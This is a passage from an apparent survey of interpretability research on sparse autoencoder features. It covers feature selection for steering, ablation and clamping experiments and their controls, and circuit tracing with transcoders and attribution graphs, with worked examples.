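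*CorrSteer* includes two controls, one with random features and one with features chosen after shuffling the record of which answers were right. Both cut Gemma 2 2B's MMLU accuracy from 52 percent without steering to about 6 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The controls therefore show that a bad choice of features does a lot of damage, but they don't show that correlation identifies causes. The improvement to 55 percent with features chosen from the unshuffled record is better evidence for that.

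### Change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, choose features by how much they disturb the model's next-token prediction, whatever the direction. They take the *k* most likely next tokens and compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\log p_j$$

with and without the feature amplified. The features with the largest absolute difference are the candidates.

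A lower *C*ₖ doesn't always mean greater confidence, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. With *k* = 2, two tokens at 50 percent each give 0.69, while tokens at 98 and 2 percent give 1.97, even though the second prediction is far more confident. The mistake doesn't affect the selection, because the method ignores the sign of the change.

The criterion does not depend on the concept. It can rule out features that do nothing, but a large change in the prediction may have little to do with the feature's label. Still, features chosen this way steered better than those chosen by output score, with average scores 13 to 41 percent higher in the three models tested. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. They also tried several groups of top-ranked features and kept the best-steering group for each SAE, which probably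 inflates the result.

The same study is the best evidence that interpretable features aren't necessarily useful for steering. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and measured how well a language model could explain each SAE's features and how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65 percent of the time. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in the least sparse. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it is weaker evidence about how to choose a feature within one.

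### Labelled examples

However, Jørgensen and Hansen chose features almost entirely by when the features fire, and those features steered the model well.

Their data are posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For every feature, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and treat the feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold. They then score how well the predictions match the actual tags:

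$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, *w* is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that fire for one topic and hardly anything else. The method uses the best of a range of thresholds, ignores tags with fewer than 50 posts, drops features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best matches.

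When they removed the output score, which is the only step that involves an intervention, performance fell only modestly. They found this surprising.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result doesn't contradict the proof by Guo and colleagues. Under that proof, observations don't determine the effect of an intervention, but they can still predict it correctly in some cases. Topics are probably a favourable case. Text about baseball usually continues with more text about baseball, so a feature that is active throughout such posts is likely to help predict baseball words. Steering towards a topic also succeeds if the model writes any of many related words, whereas Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one correct answer. Careful labels may also matter more than the type of evidence. Features with descriptions from a public database, which Jørgensen and Hansen used for comparison, steered much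 less well.

### Neighbouring features

All these methods score features one at a time, which causes problems when a dictionary has split a concept into several features. One of these features may fire often and rank high while another fires less often and ranks low, even if both push the output the same way. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) addresses this for methods that combine a hundred or more features into one steering vector.

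They first checked whether the top-ranked features are the best choice. With four common statistical scores, adding more features helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 sets drawn this way beat the original top 100. Results vary by a point or more between runs, so a few sets would do so by luck. The levelling off is therefore better evidence than the random draws that the ranking includes useless features.

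Their remedy starts from any existing ranking. It takes the highest-ranked feature and adds the features from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it, then does the same for the next feature, until the set is full. Each added feature gets a weight equal to its similarity to the closest of the original features. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four scores, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. Features with similar decoder directions have similar immediate effects on the model, so the method recovers some of what a ranking based only on activations misses, without measuring any effects.

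### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | A few prompts about the concept | One forward pass per prompt |
| Ablation | Prompts and a measurable output | One forward pass per active feature and position |
| Attribution | Prompts and a measurable output | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, for all features |
| Output score | One neutral prompt | One forward pass per feature |
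| Token confidence | One prompt | One forward pass per feature, plus one without the edit |
| Correlation during generation | About 4,000 questions with scored answers | A generated answer to each question, with no backward passes |
| Supervised labels | A labelled collection, with at least 50 examples per label | Forward passes over the whole collection |
| Neighbouring features | Contrasting examples with and without the behaviour | Forward passes over the examples, plus a search for similar directions |

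Running one pass per feature is manageable for the dictionaries of about 16,000 features that Arad and colleagues used, but not for one with 34 million. The computation needed for attribution hardly depends on the size of the dictionary, and Guo and colleagues needed at most about two hours on a graphics processor for each model and analysis. For most forums, the labelling experiments of Jørgensen and Hansen, including the steering tests, took up to a day on a server with H100 processors.

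How to choose features depends mainly on whether one can express the behaviour as a differentiable quantity. This is easy for a preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" or for the start of a refusal. Templeton and colleagues used attribution to find the features behind Claude's refusals of harmful requests. No pair of tokens represents a friendlier tone or better reasoning, so choosing features for these requires scored answers or labelled examples. Either way, the shortlisted features still have to be tested at the strength the intervention will use.

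## Does a successful intervention show that the model uses the feature?

A successful intervention shows that the model's output responds to changes along a feature's direction. To conclude that the model uses the feature, we also need to know what the feature does when the model processes ordinary text without intervention.

Sufficiency is the claim that raising the feature is enough to cause a behaviour. Researchers test it by clamping the feature to a high value in a text where it would otherwise be inactive. Necessity is the claim that the behaviour depends on the feature on natural inputs. Researchers test it by ablating the feature where it is active and checking whether the behaviour weakens. A third claim is that the feature's label describes what it does. Researchers test this with specificity controls, checking whether the feature also fires on unrelated text and whether editing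 it also changes unrelated behaviour.

None of these claims implies another. If either of two features can trigger a refusal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other still works when one is ablated. A feature the model needs to write grammatical sentences is also necessary for writing about baseball, but "baseball" would be a bad label for it.

### Three experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

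Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They called their results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. This is a stronger conclusion than that intervening on a feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and some of their experiments support it better than others.

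There is good evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label. The feature fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and in each case no other feature has a higher average activation. Clamping it to 10 times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. This was a fair test of the label, because the researchers had chosen the label from texts in which the feature fires and then edited the feature where it was inactive. A direction unrelated to the bridge would probably not have produced that answer. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the feature, since unedited Claude doesn't claim to be a bridge and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Researchers would have to ablate the feature while asking Claude which city the bridge is in to learn whether Claude needs it to answer that question.

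The code-error feature gives more evidence, because the researchers both increased and decreased its activation. The feature fires on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt" for "right", in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and invalid inputs, so it responds to more than typos. When the researchers clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum on a correct program that adds 1 and 2, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with the misspelling, the model gave the output as 3, as if the bug weren't there. With an extra prompt marker at the end, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

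The negative clamp is close to a test of whether the feature is necessary, since the feature was active on the bug and the model stopped reporting the error. But an ablation would have set the feature to zero, and clamping it to −5 times its maximum pushes the activation much further. That may be far enough to cancel the contributions of other error features, and Templeton and colleagues suspect there are many of those. The experiment shows that the direction can control whether the model treats code as faulty, but not whether the model would have missed the bug without this one feature.

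The addition feature has the most varied evidence. It fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It also fires on the name of a function `bar` that calls one of them, but not if `bar` calls a function that multiplies instead. When the researchers asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude normally answered 2. With the feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The wrong answer is informative because 3 is what addition would give, whereas an edit that merely disrupted the arithmetic could have produced any number.

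In ordinary use, when the model had to run code that really contained an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the highest attribution. This makes it plausible that the model needs the feature for that task, but an ablation is still needed to test it.

These are also favourable cases. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was one of four that Templeton and colleagues chose because they were straightforward to interpret, and they say these four don't represent the full dictionary. They also had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A feature can match its label whenever it fires and still be inactive in many of the texts where the model uses the concept.

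### Values and pathways that ordinary text doesn't use

All of these clamps set a feature to a value that it doesn't have in ordinary text. The nonlinear response to steering strength suggests that the feature's effect may be different at such values. If they are needed only because one feature has to stand in for a group of related ones, the model does use the feature, as one of several. But the edit may instead change the output through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

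Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen even when a researcher only copies values from one real input to another. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes the three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third value, because the second is always 0 and the output doesn't depend on the first.

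Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run with the input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value. The projections of the two hidden vectors on this direction are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as it would for the input 5, although its normal computation does not use this direction.

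The direction works because it combines the first hidden value, which is disconnected (it varies with the input but can't affect the output), with the second, which is dormant (it could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input). The patch uses the variation in the first value to change the second, which changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. After a text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts the name that appears only once, partly by tracking the order of the names. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the hidden neurons of one MLP layer that would switch the order information when patched. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8 percent. They then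 removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, which can't affect anything by itself. A direction that carried the information should have kept its effect, but the remaining part reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, reducing the preference by 140.7 percent before the removal and 127.5 percent after.

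The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing weights that don't seem to store it.

One objection is that the distinction between real and dormant routes is arbitrary. This is true in the three-value network, where rotating the hidden values turns the misleading direction into the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but point out that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Another objection is that the MLP layer may really hold the information in two forms that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

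SAE features are probably less exposed to this problem. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to it than directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the input dimensions don't affect the output, leaving many possible disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues also found their misleading direction by searching for one with the desired effect, while SAE training doesn't take effects into account. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and keeps the one that works best reintroduces some of that search.

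### Why an ablation can miss a feature that matters

Ablation sets a feature to zero, which is a normal value for the feature itself because a sparse feature is usually zero. However, ablation can have no effect even when the model uses the feature.

One cause is that later layers can compensate for the intervention. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others, who found that ablating a component of a large language model can activate normally dormant backup components in later layers. Anyone who looked only at the final output would then underestimate the ablated component's contribution.

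Other features in the same layer can also carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word. They ablated each feature, then applied the logit lens to the same layer's activations to see how highly the feature's word still ranked. In the Llama Scope SAEs, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96 to 98 percent of features. In most of the SAEs for Gemma models, the figure was between 62 and 71 percent.

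The reconstruction error may also contain part of the concept, and most ablations leave that error in place. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts some dispute about how much the error matters. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than a random change of the same length, which suggested that SAEs make their errors in directions to which the model is especially sensitive. Later studies instead compared the error with an equally long step from one real activation towards another, and found that the error was no worse. Such a step presumably changes information that the model uses, so this result gives little reason to ignore the error in ablations.

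Engels and colleagues also looked at what the error contains, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the error vector and could predict 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance. Pure noise would not be predictable, so SAEs miss some things systematically. Engels and colleagues suspect that the predictable part includes concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet. The rest seems to be of a different kind, since a new SAE trained on it reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features. Both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

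A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily help. With sparsity fixed, the unpredictable part in the middle layers stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, and larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. A good reconstruction score provides little reassurance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual's research log, reports that the share of variance explained can rise with scale merely because the activations vary more, while the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour less well.

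### Ablations on ordinary text

Despite these obstacles, ablations often have measurable effects. Cho and colleagues ablated their single-word features wherever they were active on web text and measured the change in the word's logit. As a control for each feature, they ablated a random feature from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the original's. Ablating the single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven pairings of a model with an SAE family.

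Many of these effects are small. For number words, the logit fell by 0.52 on average, which cuts a word's odds by about 40 percent. For ordinary nouns, by far the largest group, it fell by 0.06, which cuts the odds by about 6 percent. The decoder directions of these features mostly promote the feature's own word, so subtracting one should lower that word's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues compared the features with others whose directions were similarly aligned with words, and the difference remained in eight of nine cases. The measure is still narrow, because a change in one word's logit may not change the model's behaviour in a way that a user would notice.

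In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether features are necessary for a more useful ability, picking up a task from the prompt. They gave Gemma 2 2B four kinds of task: continuing a repeated sequence of random words, finding the label that goes with certain trigger words, applying rules about invented words such as "storpist", and translating single words after a few examples. For each task, they selected the features that were active on the last token of at least 90 percent of the prompts, and checked that this held across different prompt templates and examples. They then ablated the selected features together, keeping the reconstruction error, on examples the model had answered correctly.

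For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly as the targeted ones. The table gives accuracy after the targeted ablation, then average accuracy after the random ones, with the number of features in brackets. Without ablation, accuracy would be 100 percent. The Matryoshka SAE is a TopK variant that learns nested dictionaries of several sizes.

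| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 95.7% / 98.3% (5) | 65.1% / 95.7% (5) | 64.3% / 95.8% (4) |
| Trigger words | 76.5% / 93.4% (25) | 18.4% / 93.6% (9) | 19.9% / 94.7% (14) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% / 94.4% (78) | 47.1% / 95.7% (22) | 17.9% / 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% (27) | 72.9% / 98.2% (14) | 66.0% / 97.5% (16) |

The targeted ablation did more damage than the random ablation in all twelve cases, and far more in most of them. This is strong evidence that the model needs these sets of features for the tasks, though not that it needs each feature in a set. The random sets rule out the explanation that removing any few equally active features would do the same, but the selected features may also matter for many other things the model does. The results also depend heavily on the SAE. On the invented rules, removing 78 features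 of the ReLU SAE left accuracy at 71.3 percent, while removing 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE reduced it to 17.9 percent.

Hoang and colleagues also ablated single features in many different contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features changed the logits in the same direction each time. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that fell within a small number of directions. The effects of the features behind the prompt-based tasks were mostly scattered. That makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the token to be copied changes from one context to the next. Such a feature can still have a function when its effects are scattered, but a label based on the words it promotes would be wrong in most contexts.

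### Features that match a concept but never fire

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to tell why an ablation failed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gets around this with a synthetic model that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model drops the ten least important and represents the other 22. The study trained two TopK SAEs on it, one good and one deliberately bad, and matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. It then scored each ablation by its specificity:

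$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in the target feature's output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

A score near 1 means that the ablation affected the target no more than everything else. The median score in the good SAE was 134, so ablating most of its matched features affected the target far more than everything else. But two of its 22 matched features never fired when their concept was present, and ablating them had no effect. Their decoder directions were still almost perfect, with cosine similarities above 0.999. In the bad SAE, 18 matches met the study's threshold of 0.90, and three of those never fired.

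The paper's headline figure is much higher, at up to 77 percent (17 of 22 matches). It comes from an earlier run of the bad SAE and includes matches that did not meet the threshold.

All five inert matches in the later run have the same cause. The synthetic model had placed two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single feature for the line. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE feature fires for one of the pair and never for the other. Steering it in the negative direction still raised the output of the other feature, with specificity scores between 143 and 310. A researcher who only steered would therefore conclude that the SAE feature represents that other feature's concept, even though ablation alone would suggest that the two are unrelated.

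It isn't known how common this is in language models. The study tested 83 concepts on GPT-2 small with a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven matches met it, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of the seven never fired.

### Would another SAE give the same answer?

Since an SAE's features depend partly on its random seed, the result of an ablation might hold for only one training run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li ablated a feature, then separately ablated its closest match in an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the pair passed when

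$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

with both sums taken over the same images. In other words, the difference between the changes could be at most half as long as the first change.

The share of pairs that passed was 12 percent at layer 6 of the encoder DINOv2, 41 percent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 percent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, so the passes aren't due to chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions both matched well. Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures, because letting several features of the second SAE stand in for one feature of the first raised the number of passes only slightly.

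Li also tested a check that takes less compute because it compares what the two features add at the edited layer, without running the later layers. It wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the kind of SAE. Cho and colleagues compared features for the same words from two SAE families on the same Gemma models, and found that ablating one family's features disturbed later layers more. The high redundancy of the Llama Scope features might also be due to the kind of SAE, but those SAEs belong to different language models, so the models could be responsible instead.

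Evidence from October 2026 is more encouraging. Peng and colleagues found a stable core of features across dictionary sizes. They also trained SAEs on five different collections of text, and any two of these SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions without requiring sparsity, most pairs had no overlap and none had more than 15 percent. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew but returned in still larger dictionaries, as the researchers' theory predicts.

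This makes it hard to dismiss SAE features as accidents of training. But Peng and colleagues matched features without intervening on them, and Li's results show that well-matched features can have different effects. Both studies also used models that don't generate text. For language models, it remains unclear how many shared features would also have the same effect when ablated.

### Controls for a convincing study

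The addition feature is a good candidate for a complete test because we can derive precise predictions from its label. A researcher could first repeat the experiment with the feature clamped to a value it takes on code that contains addition. If the model still answers 3 instead of 2, the effect does not depend on a value that never occurs naturally.

To test necessity, the researcher would ablate the feature on many programs that add numbers and weren't used to select it, while keeping the reconstruction error. If the model still gets the sums right, the researcher would then ablate the feature together with other features that are active on addition, and check whether later layers restore the answer. The researcher would need to do both before treating a lack of effect as decent evidence that the model doesn't need the feature.

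Each edit needs a matched control. For an ablation, the control is to ablate the same number of features from the same SAE, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly. For a clamp, an equally long step between two real activations is a harder test than a step in a random direction, and the dispute over SAE errors shows that the choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates the features that a probe relies on, the features that the model's output is sensitive to, and a random set of the same size, to distinguish information that drives behaviour from information that can be read.

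The researcher would need to test the label on code that subtracts or multiplies, and on text without any arithmetic. If ablating the feature makes the model worse at all calculations, the label "addition" is too narrow. Finally, the researcher would look for a matching feature in an SAE trained with another seed, and preferably also in an SAE of another kind, and repeat the ablation there. This step takes the most work if the researcher has to train a new SAE, but some open models, including Gemma 2 2B, already have public SAEs from more than one family.

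## How do feature interventions reveal the steps of a computation?

To find the steps of a computation, researchers have to edit a feature at one layer and measure what happens to features at later layers. If they measure only the effect on the model's output, they can learn that several features at a layer matter, but not that one acts through another. On the prompt about Kobe Bryant's state, Templeton and colleagues found that the Los Angeles Lakers feature and the California feature both had large effects on Claude's preference for "Sacramento". Both features came from the same layer, where neither can influence the other, so this result can't show that the model gets from the Lakers to California and from there to Sacramento.

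### Holding an intermediate feature still

Suppose feature A, in an early layer, has an activation of 2, and feature B is in a later layer. Each unit of A raises B by 0.5 and raises the output directly by 1, and each unit of B raises the output by 4. Ablating A lowers B by 1, so the output falls by 4 through B and by 2 directly, or 6 in total. If a researcher ablates A but holds B at its original value, the output falls by only 2. The difference of 4 is the part of A's effect that passes through B.

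*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied this kind of test to open Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One prompt ends "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to take the noun into account before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were already active at the word "is". In examples where the answer was "an", ablating such features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had gotten wrong. When the answer was "a", the more common article, neither edit had much effect.

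The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while freezing the model's other features. The ablations then did less harm, and the amplifications hurt as often as they helped. So the "accountant" features work largely through other features, probably those that promote a particular article. Freezing the other features all at once doesn't show which ones are involved.

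### Sparse feature circuits

A prompt with 1,000 active features has about half a million pairs of them, too many to test one by one. In 2024, Marks and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates the effects with gradients instead. Its result is a sparse feature circuit, a small network of features and the connections between them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and encode its activations with SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each feature at each token position becomes a node. So does each reconstruction error, as a single undivided vector.
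2. Choose a number *m* to explain, such as the log-probability of "have" minus that of "has". Use attribution to estimate how much *m* would change if the node took its value from the other prompt.
3. Average the estimates over all the pairs, and drop the nodes whose average effect is below a threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between the remaining nodes, and drop the weak ones.

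Ordinary attribution underestimates the effects of nodes in the earliest layers. For better estimates, Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between a node's two values.

The effect of a connection from an upstream node *u* to a downstream node *d* is approximately

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u_{\text{other}} - u_{\text{original}})$$

Ablating A in the example above gives the connection from A to B an effect of 4 × 0.5 × (−2) = −4. The residual stream at one layer influences the residual stream at the next both directly and through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect part, so the effect of the direct connection includes only what the other connections don't explain.

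These are all estimates, so the finished circuit needs a test with real interventions. Marks and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside the circuit and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every node is mean-ablated. If *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 for nothing and 4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit instead and compute the same score for everything else. A score near 0 means that the circuit left out little that could do the task without it.

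They tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, with prompt pairs they had not used to find the circuits.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Neurons to ablate before the ability disappears | hundreds | thousands |

Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuits removed the ability, even with all the SAE errors left in place. The comparison with neurons is somewhat unfair, because an error node contains a whole vector but counts as one node. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different ones. Neurons may not be so much worse, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the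 Neuron Basis* (2026) indicates.

Marks and colleagues examined in detail the circuits that Pythia and Gemma use for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girls" and not with "teacher". In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track a noun's number and stay active until its phrase ends. The researchers used only 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they account for only about a fifth of the models' performance.

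A circuit can also show that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped contexts in which Pythia makes similar predictions and found circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, where the model predicted "to", one feature promoted it after words that can take an infinitive, and another was active on the objects of verbs and prepositions. Circuits also help researchers choose which features to remove, as in an experiment that made a classifier less dependent on gender.

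### Why transcoders make connections easier to trace

The factor ∂*d*/∂*u* is the weak point of this method. There is usually an MLP between two SAEs, and its neurons switch on and off depending on their input. The derivative therefore differs for every input and can be misleading for large edits.

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. Its encoder reads the MLP's input, and its decoder predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. When feature *s* of one transcoder is active, it adds *f*ₛ**d**ₛ to the residual stream. Feature *t* of a later transcoder reads the stream with its encoder direction **w**ₜ. At the same token position, *s* therefore contributes

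$$f_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{w}_t)$$

to the score of *t* before its activation function. If *s* has an activation of 5, **d**ₛ is (0.6, 0.8) and **w**ₜ is (2, −0.5), the dot product is 0.8 and the contribution is 4. Doubling *s* doubles the contribution, with no MLP in between to change it.

This ignores two nonlinear parts of a transformer, attention and the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer. Both become linear if one fixes the attention weights and scaling factors at their values on a given prompt. One can then also calculate the connections between features at different token positions.

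### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that turned these connections into maps of a model's computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the method and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The weight of a connection, or edge, is

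$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell} \mathbf{d}_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, \mathbf{w}_t$$

The sum runs over the layers ℓ where *s* writes before *t* reads. The matrix *J*ℓ combines all the routes from layer ℓ to *t* through the residual stream and the attention layers, with the nonlinear parts held fixed.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a model with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in layer 1.

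Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose output often differs from the original's. To correct this, Ameisen and colleagues add back the reconstruction errors for each prompt and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

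The attribution graph of a prompt has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges entering each node to add up to 1. If *A* is now the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence of nodes on one another, over paths of any length, is

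$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In their introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

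The graph contains a two-step path. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on this path.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. They chose the labels and groups beforehand, then inhibited one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with capitals. These results fit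 a computation with two branches, one for the state and the other for the kind of answer.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" ones. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely damaged the model.

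The result supports the claim that the model represents the state in the middle of the computation and that later layers use it to choose the city. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this route and how much from the shortcut. The swap alone also doesn't rule out that "California" features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Making the same swap on a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would test this, since the answer should change to Los Angeles rather than Sacramento.

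Interventions can also show where in a text a step happens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and adding a "green" feature changed the final word only when done at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan as far ahead as Haiku did.

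### How much the interventions test

The intervention method guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Adding its decoder direction at each one as the model runs could count the same effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause some of the change at layer 3. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edited MLP outputs in advance, up to a chosen layer, and hold them at those values.

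This also blocks most knock-on effects before that layer. A feature in those earlier layers changes by almost exactly what its direct edge predicts, because the edge and the edit use the same decoder and encoder directions. If a graph contains the path A → B → C, inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, so only the changes in C and the output really test the graph. In the Dallas example, the fall in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore be weak evidence, while the fall in "say Austin" and the new answers are stronger evidence.

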